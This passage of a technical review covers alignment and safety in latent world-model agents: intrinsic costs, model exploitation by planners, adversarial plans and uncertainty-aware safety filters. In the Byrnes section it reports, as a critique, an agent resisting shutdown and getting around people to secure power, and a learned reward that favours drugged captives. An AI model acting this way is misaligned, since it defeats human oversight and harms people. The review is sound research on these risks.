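- **Critic.** In 2022, Meta AI listed how to train it among the open questions. The learned value of Destrade and colleagues is a partial counterpart, but it predicts the number of steps to a goal, not future damage or discomfort.
- **Guardrails.** The parking shield and the constraint of Nath and colleagues both check every predicted step against fixed limits, although neither study set out to build LeCun's design.
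- **Curiosity.** LeCun suggested it as one of the intrinsic drives. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) finds that the planning cost in such models consists of a goal term and a term for uncertainty, and that none of them computes a reward for visiting informative states.

None of these systems has both a fixed intrinsic cost with a range of drives and a critic trained to predict that cost. The part of the proposal that is supposed to determine the agent's behavior therefore has the least evidence.

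### Byrnes's objection

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2023) argues that the intrinsic cost is the least specified part of LeCun's proposal. He collects everything specific that LeCun's paper says about it and finds a few lists of possible terms, such as pain, hunger, curiosity, the company of humans and joy in people nearby, without code for any of them.

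One of his two arguments concerns the selfish terms. A robot with a cost for a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply and, if people might refuse to recharge it, to get around them. Removing hunger and pain from the list would not be enough to prevent this, because almost any goal gives an agent some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Curiosity may also be necessary for learning.

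The other argument concerns the terms meant to make the machine kind. The paper doesn't explain how to compute them, so Byrnes offers what he admits is a guess. People watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A network learns to reproduce the ratings, and the designer then freezes it and makes it part of the intrinsic cost. Such a network might give its best score to a room of people strapped to beds and drugged until they praise the machine.

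This example involves two separate problems of generalisation. The rating network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. An error in either can make a terrible plan look excellent.

Byrnes argues that LeCun's incomplete account of motives is a serious gap, even in a vision paper that leaves every module unfinished. A capable agent built without a solution to this problem would be dangerous, he says, and nobody knows how long finding one will take. He doesn't claim it is impossible to solve. He sees occasional human kindness as decent but not conclusive evidence that some intrinsic cost would work.

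The objection is convincing against the claim that the architecture makes an agent safe by design, and the later guardrails don't resolve it, since the lecture doesn't explain how to compute them either. It is much weaker against present systems. The rule against jackknifing a trailer is easy to write as a limit on one angle, and a parking program cannot secure its own power supply. The difficulty grows as the agent can bring about a wider range of situations and as the intended outcome becomes harder to measure.

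### When the representation changes and the cost does not

A commenter on Byrnes's post replied that Byrnes had misread the design. The intrinsic cost takes as input the latent states from perception and the world model, not raw pixels, and the passages Byrnes quotes support this. This matters because a film of happy people and a room of happy people can look much alike to a camera, but a good world model has to distinguish them, since what happens next is different. A network that takes the model's latent states as input could use that distinction.

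Byrnes accepted that this might reduce the first generalisation problem but saw no reason why it would disappear. He added that labelling becomes harder, because people can judge a video frame, but a latent state may also encode how the system interprets the scene, which nobody can read directly.

He replied that LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning", but the world model continues to learn, so its latent states change. A fixed cost function applied to those states will eventually measure something different from what it measured at first.

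In the loop, the encoder places the wreck, X, at (2, −1), and no other state has a negative second coordinate. A designer could therefore freeze the rule "high cost if the second coordinate is below −0.5", which penalises only the wreck. Suppose further training reverses the sign of that coordinate in every state, and the dynamics model adjusts to match. X is now at (2, 1), while B and C, which are on the road, are at (0, −2) and (3, −2). The frozen rule now penalises B and C but not the wreck. Every prediction is still correct and all latent distances are the same as before, so the change would not show up in the prediction loss or in the success rate of a goal-image planner.

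Real training will rarely produce such a clean reversal, but smaller shifts could move a learned boundary without anyone noticing. Four remedies are available.

One solution is to **freeze the encoder**. Kim, Nath, Nakamura and Chandra, with their colleagues, all train the world model first, stop its training, and then train the recognisers on top. This solves the problem completely, but the agent can't learn to perceive anything new. The Skittles filter, which failed on stiff M&M's bags, would always fail on them. A milder version freezes only the encoder and lets the dynamics model continue to learn. The dynamics model's training targets are then always encodings of the same kind, so a recogniser trained on encoded images still applies. Freezing is probably the best choice for a robot with a fixed set of tasks. It would defeat much of the purpose of LeCun's agent, which is supposed to keep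 learning about the world.

A developer can also retrain the recognisers after each update to the world model, by storing the labelled images instead of their latent states and encoding them again. The labels stay fixed while the network's weights change. Old hazards need no new labels, so the recordings labelled by hand for the Skittles test would serve for any number of updates. Each update also requires a new calibration, because the guarantees of conformal prediction assume that the model does not change after calibration.

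*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version without separate rounds. The encoder trains at the same time as the recognisers, which are small networks that predict the observed reward and cost. This requires a steady supply of true costs, which a simulator provides but a household robot mostly lacks. The maze tests of Mootz and colleagues also showed that joint training doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps the necessary detail.

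Another commenter treats immutability as a matter of degree and argues that if the world model learns slowly enough, the recognisers and the people who supervise them can keep up with it. For a widely used system, the commenter suggests, this might mean little change over five years, which is close to freezing the encoder.

**The rule can be written in physical units.** In the parking system, a network decodes positions and angles from the latent states, and the rules about collisions and jackknifing use those values in metres and degrees. If the representation changes, developers only have to retrain the decoder, and they can check its output against physical measurements. The rule can stay fixed, as LeCun wanted. This works for any hazard that someone can measure, including those on roads, with trailers and on table tops. Kindness and distress have no agreed unit, so for those the system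 again depends on people's labels.

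## How planning exploits errors in the model and in the learned reward

Every objective described so far scores predictions, and some predictions are wrong. A planner scores thousands of candidate plans and keeps the best, so it favours plans that score better than they should. Model exploitation means choosing actions that score well only because the model or the learned reward is wrong.

### Why the lowest predicted cost is usually too low

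Suppose a planner compares plans that are all equally good, each with a true cost of 10. Each predicted cost is off by a random error, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any single predicted cost is right on average, but the lowest of many is not:

| Number of candidates | Lowest predicted cost, on average | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 |
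| 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 9,000 | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The last two rows correspond to one round and one full search of LeWorldModel's planner on the block-pushing task. Decision theorists call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates the underestimate by $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $N$ is the number of candidates. For 9,000 candidates this gives $4.3\sigma$, a little above the exact value. The underestimate doubles when the errors double but grows slowly with the number of candidates.

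So far this does no harm, because all the plans are equally good. It becomes harmful when some plans have larger errors than others. Suppose one candidate in 90 uses unusual actions that are rare in the training data. These plans have a true cost of 15, and their errors have a standard deviation of 4. With 90 candidates, the planner picks the unusual one about 3% of the time. With 9,000 candidates, 100 of them unusual, it picks an unusual one about 74% of the time. The average true cost of the chosen plan rises from 10.2 to 13.7, so the larger search gives a worse result. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also warns that more candidates make over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data.

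The formula assumes that the candidates do not depend on the errors. The cross-entropy method breaks this assumption because it draws each new round of candidates around the best-scoring ones from the last round. If those scored well by mistake, the search continues in a region where the model is wrong. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a prediction to test.

If every predicted cost is too low by the same amount, the order of the candidates stays the same, as *CriticJEPA* (2026) points out, so the error doesn't affect the choice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found such a case, in which all its planners overestimated returns by roughly 2 points. It found no evidence that adding gradient-based optimisation made exploitation worse than sampling alone. An overestimate alone therefore doesn't prove exploitation.

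An error that shifts every predicted state by the same amount can change how plans rank. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and two plans really end at 1 and −2, so their squared distances to the goal are 1 and 4. If the model predicts both end points 2 units too far to the right, they appear at 3 and 0, and the worse plan appears to reach the goal exactly.

### Telling the faults apart

When a plan fails despite a good predicted score, the cause is likely one of three faults. The dynamics model may have predicted the wrong outcome. The model may have predicted the right outcome, but the distance or the classifier scored it wrongly. Or the plan may have led to a state outside the training data, where neither the prediction nor the score is reliable.

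In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first two faults by executing 300 candidate action sequences from the same starting state in a simulator and encoding the real outcomes. They use the latent distance to rank the predicted outcomes and the real ones, then compare both rankings with the true physical error. The dynamics model is at fault if the distance ranks the real outcomes well but the predicted ones badly, and the distance is at fault if it ranks both badly.

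For LeWorldModel on PushT, the rank correlation rose from 0.19 with predicted outcomes to 0.63 with real ones, so prediction errors caused much of the problem, though the distance was also imperfect. On Reacher, with the goal image rendered in the same way as the outcomes, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.98. On Cube it was near zero in both cases, so better predictions would not have helped. Li, Wang and colleagues could not distinguish prediction errors from flaws in the distance, because their ranking audit scored only predicted outcomes.

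The third fault can produce either pattern, so identifying it requires another comparison. A developer can repeat the test on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data. If the ranking is good there but bad on the planner's own candidates, the problem is poor coverage, meaning that the training data include too few of the relevant states and actions.

| Fault | Ranking of predicted outcomes | Ranking of real outcomes | Held-out recordings |
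|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | Bad | Good | Also bad |
| Wrong distance or classifier | Bad | Bad | Also bad |
| Outside the training data | Bad | Good or bad | Good |

The remedies also differ. Fixing a coverage problem requires new data, and *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes collecting it by executing selected actions and retraining the model on the results. Comparing the model with held-out recordings won't reveal a systematic mistake in the recordings, because the held-out ones contain the same mistake and the model will seem accurate.

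Jia and colleagues check whether the search missed every good plan by scoring a solution known to work. If its predicted cost is lower than that of every candidate, the search caused the failure, because the planner would have chosen the solution if it had found it. On PushT with *DINO-WM*, the known solution had the lowest predicted cost in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, its predicted cost was never lower than that of the planner's candidates.

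On Metaworld, the distance worked well when applied to real outcomes, giving a success a better score than a failure in 94% of random pairs. When applied to predictions, it did so in only 54%, which is close to guessing. Jia and colleagues then chose actions without the model. They averaged the actions from the 30 most similar stretches of human or scripted demonstrations and executed the result, which solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87.

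*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) measures how much each fault costs in physical units. It executes 128 candidates and splits the planner's loss into two parts:

$$q_{\text{chosen}} - q_{\text{best}} = \big(q_{\text{chosen}} - q_{\text{real}}\big) + \big(q_{\text{real}} - q_{\text{best}}\big)$$

Here $q$ is the final task error, and $q_{\text{real}}$ is the error of the candidate that the planner would choose if it computed the latent distance from real outcomes instead of predicted ones. Suppose the chosen plan misses the goal by 9 centimetres, that candidate by 5, and the best candidate by 2. Wrong predictions then account for 4 centimetres of the error and the latent distance for 3.

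Replacing the dynamics model with the simulator is another way to test whether the model's errors matter. The test is worth running before improving the model, because the results vary by task. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026), perfect predictions lowered success on TwoRoom by 5 to 8 percentage points when the planner used straight-line distance. When it used a distance that follows a graph of latent states, the planner solved every TwoRoom problem with perfect predictions, and success on Cube and PushT rose by 7 to 24 points. In *IMWM* (2026), perfect predictions barely helped, because the remaining failures came from the search.

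### Plans that work only in the model

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare planning to the search for an adversarial image, which is optimised until a classifier confidently misclassifies it. They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to do so when executed.

To measure how often a search ends in such a plan, they let the planner run for its usual number of rounds and save its plan after each round. They execute every saved plan in the simulator from the same starting state. The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that at least one saved plan solves.

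On Wall, with the released *DINO-WM*, the cross-entropy method found a working plan at some point for 122 of 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122 (52%). Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the rate ranged from 0% to 68%. It was at least 14% in seven of them and at most 8% in the other six. The measure may somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a plan that ends at the edge of the tolerance can succeed in one round and fail in the next by chance. Chance cannot explain the large fall in success on Wall, but it may account for more of the 16% rate on Cube, where success fell only from 68% to 64%.

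Adversarial plans are hard to detect from the model's predictions. Tian and colleagues tried to tell them apart from working plans using predicted cost, distance from the training data and other standard measures of novelty. None did much better than guessing, probably because the search had already selected plans whose predicted outcome looks like success. Limiting the actions to the range seen in training lowered the rate of adversarial plans on Wall from 52% to 37%, but left it at 16% on Cube, where most individual actions were ordinary and the model mispredicted their combination.

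### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues' remedy, the round-trip check, tests whether a plan's actions match the movement the model predicts for them. The models in this study predict one latent state for every block of five actions. A small network $g$ receives two consecutive states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them. It learns this from real recordings, where the states and actions are both available.

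The network estimates the sum of the actions because the states do not determine the individual actions. An agent that moves one step right and then two steps up ends in the same place as one that moves two steps up and then one step right. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variation in the sum, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than predicting their average.

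During planning, the check rolls out each candidate as usual and compares the estimated sums with the planned ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\lVert g(\hat z_t, \hat z_{t+1}) - s(a_t)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \tilde C = C + \lambda r$$

$H$ is the number of blocks and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the actions in block $t$. The weight $\lambda$ is adjusted in each round so that the penalty $r$ and the predicted cost $C$ vary on comparable scales. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5, a plan with a predicted cost of 1 and a penalty of 6 gets a total of 4, while a plan with a predicted cost of 2 and a penalty of 1 gets 2.5. The planner therefore chooses the second plan, although the first has the lower predicted cost.

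The table shows how often the final plan succeeded when carried out without replanning. MPPI (model predictive path integral control) is a planner that averages its candidate plans, giving more weight to those that score better. JEPA-WM is another released world model.

| Model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success without check | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DINO-WM* | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
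| *DINO-WM* | Wall | Cross-entropy | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | Cross-entropy | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | Cross-entropy | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| LeWorldModel | PushT | Cross-entropy | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | Cross-entropy | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| *DINO-WM* | PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 0% | 100% | 92% |

The check adds at most 3.1% to the planning time. It helps most where many plans are adversarial and can lower success where few are, so a developer should first measure the share of adversarial plans, for which about 50 separate problems are enough. The gain on Reacher is small, possibly because the sum of the turning forces on a joint is a weaker indicator of where the arm ends up.

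Replanning removes part of the problem. On Wall, the standard procedure stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and then makes a second plan. It succeeds in 88% of cases without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, the check raises success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

The high rate on Wall came largely from a mistake in the data. For each unit of action, the agent moved two units in the recorded images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, and the planner found overly large actions that exploited the contradiction. The model's validation loss was normal because the held-out recordings had the same mistake. Retraining on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The check reached 76% without anyone having to find the mistake, while a penalty on disagreement between five dynamics models reached 61%.

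The check can miss errors that leave the actions and the predicted movement consistent. If the model correctly predicts a gripper's path but wrongly predicts that a slipping cube will stay in the gripper, the network might still recover the right sum. The check also can't correct a distance that ranks the wrong outcome as better. Small changes to a goal image can also make planning fail. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) used such changes to cut success on PushT from 87% to 32%.

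### Why a wrong model is almost always exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be wrong without ever misleading an agent about which policy is better. It calls two models exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{learned}}(\pi') > J_{\text{learned}}(\pi)$$

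$J$ is the expected discounted reward, computed with the same reward function in both models. On the one-way loop, suppose one policy usually turns from A to B and another usually turns into the skid. If a learned model wrongly predicts that the skid leads straight to the goal, it ranks the second policy above the first, and the pair is exploitable.

The main theorem covers policies that assign a probability to each action in each state. It makes these assumptions:

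- There are finitely many states and actions, every state is reachable, and there are at least two actions.
- Neither model gives every policy the same value.
- The two models do not rank all policies in exactly the same order.
- The set of policies contains an open subset, which means that it includes some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are only slightly different.

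Under these assumptions, the two models are always exploitable. The proof uses the direction of change to a policy that increases its value fastest. If this direction differs between the models anywhere in the open subset, some small change to the policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other, so the models rank the old and new policies in opposite orders. If the direction is the same throughout the subset, the models must rank all policies in the same order, which the third assumption rules out.

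Restricting the agent to good policies does not avoid this. The theorem also applies to the set of all policies whose value is within a fixed distance of the best, however small, and to policies that nearly always choose the same action. The theorem does not cover a finite list of policies, such as a set of action sequences that a planner compares. Exploitation is sometimes impossible for such a list, but no simple condition is known to guarantee this.

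The same theorem applies to a wrong reward function with correct dynamics. Whenever a wrong model ranks two policies in the wrong order, some wrong reward would produce the same error under the true dynamics. The agent's preference between policies is therefore not enough to tell whether the model or the reward is wrong.

The theorem proves that a reversal exists, but the difference in value may be tiny, and the agent may never find it. The more useful result concerns reversals larger than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ under both models. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two models' next-state probabilities, measured by total variation: the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any event, for any state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal exists as long as

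$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, and $H$ is the safe horizon. For $\delta = 0.01$ and a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon is $(2 + \sqrt{400})/2 = 11$ steps. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.0001 extends it to 101 steps, so a model must be about 100 times as accurate to plan safely about ten times as far.

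A two-state example shows that the limit cannot be higher. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a trap, and nothing afterwards. One action is harmless, and the other has a 1% chance of leading to the trap. The learned model swaps the two actions. With an effective horizon of 11, always taking the harmless action is worth 11 points and always taking the risky one is worth 10, so the wrong action has the higher value in the learned model by exactly one point. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the values are 100 and about 50, so the agent loses about half the reward from the same 1% error.

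This guarantee is of little practical use for a latent world model. If the model's prediction is completely wrong for even one action in one state, $\delta$ equals 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes finitely many states. If its measure of error were extended to models that predict a single exact vector, a prediction with even a tiny error would count as completely wrong. The formula is more helpful as a reason to keep plans short where the model is unreliable.

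### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A safety filter has the same weakness as a planner, because its safety policy searches for actions with a high predicted safety value. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a model on drives that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to predict a drive into that region, the car in the prediction suddenly jumped to a safe place. A basic latent safety filter would have accepted such a drive.

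Their method, UNISafe, adds unreliable predictions to the set of failures:

1. Train several networks to predict the next latent state from the current state and action. Each outputs a bell curve, so it can express that the outcome is partly random.
2. Measure how much the networks disagree. The uncertainty $u$ is the entropy (a measure of spread) of all their predictions combined, minus the average entropy of each, so randomness that all the networks expect does not count.
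3. Use conformal prediction on held-out recordings to set a threshold $\epsilon$ that familiar recordings rarely exceed.
4. Replace the failure margin with the lower of two numbers:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\big\}$$

5. Train the safety value and the safety policy with this new margin.

The positive constant $\kappa$ puts the second number on a suitable scale. The second number is negative when $u$ exceeds the threshold, so the filter treats an unpredictable transition like an accident. Because the safety value accounts for future states, the filter also keeps the robot out of states from which it can no longer avoid an unpredictable transition.

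Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack without toppling the top one, with 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Not completed | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ordinary ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

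UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the basic filter, but it overrode five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. The method in the last row uses a simpler measure of disagreement, the variance of the networks' average predictions. It prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe, but the arm left more than a quarter of its attempts unfinished.

How well UNISafe recognises unsafe states depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with a Dubins car whose training data contained no failures, it recognised 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. When the threshold was raised by 0.3, it recognised only 43% of the unsafe states. The conformal guarantee limits only how often the filter wrongly flags a familiar transition, so it does not prevent such misses. It does not cover unfamiliar transitions because nobody has a representative sample of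 them.

### Becoming more cautious when predictions prove wrong

Networks trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. *When World Models Lie* tests this with a car that enters a slippery area and suddenly travels 1.5 times as fast as in any training recording. UNISafe's networks still made similar predictions, their uncertainty stayed below the threshold, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adjusts its threshold when the safety values of successive states are inconsistent. It also failed, because its value network had learned from the same wrong model and its outputs remained consistent.

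The method in *When World Models Lie* compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. It measures the error as the latent distance between the predicted state and the encoded one:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert_2$$

The filter uses recent errors to choose a radius $q$ and then looks for the worst safety value within that radius of the next prediction:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z_{t+1}\rVert \le q} V(z)$$

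If this value falls below the safety threshold, the safety policy takes over. The radius is small when the predictions are accurate, so the filter rarely interferes. When the car entered the slippery area, the prediction errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. In the simulated tests, the target is for 20% of errors to exceed the radius, so the method starts with the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius raises this percentile by 4 points, and each error inside lowers it by 1, so the percentile stays about the same if one error in five is outside. The radius cannot exceed a fixed maximum calibrated on earlier recordings. The filter starts with this maximum because there are no past errors yet.

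The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, it had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the other filters. When the researchers delayed the images or changed the time between predictions, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled because UNISafe kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. The adaptive filter had the highest success rate, though it also left more attempts unfinished than under ordinary conditions.

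The researchers replayed recorded movements in 480 runs on a real arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When a sudden jerk threw the tomato, both UNISafe and the adaptive filter prevented many of the failures. When the images arrived late, the adaptive filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The adaptive filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 for UNISafe, because it searches for the worst nearby state. This was still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second.

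The adaptive filter responds only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it offers little protection if the first error causes the accident. UNISafe can stop a robot before it tries an unfamiliar action, but only if its networks disagree. The adaptive filter's formal guarantee is weak. With the settings for the simulated arm, it allows the error to exceed the radius on a share of steps up to 30% plus $17/T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee holds only with 95% probability, and only if the run resembles the calibration recordings, which may contain none of the filter's own evasive movements.
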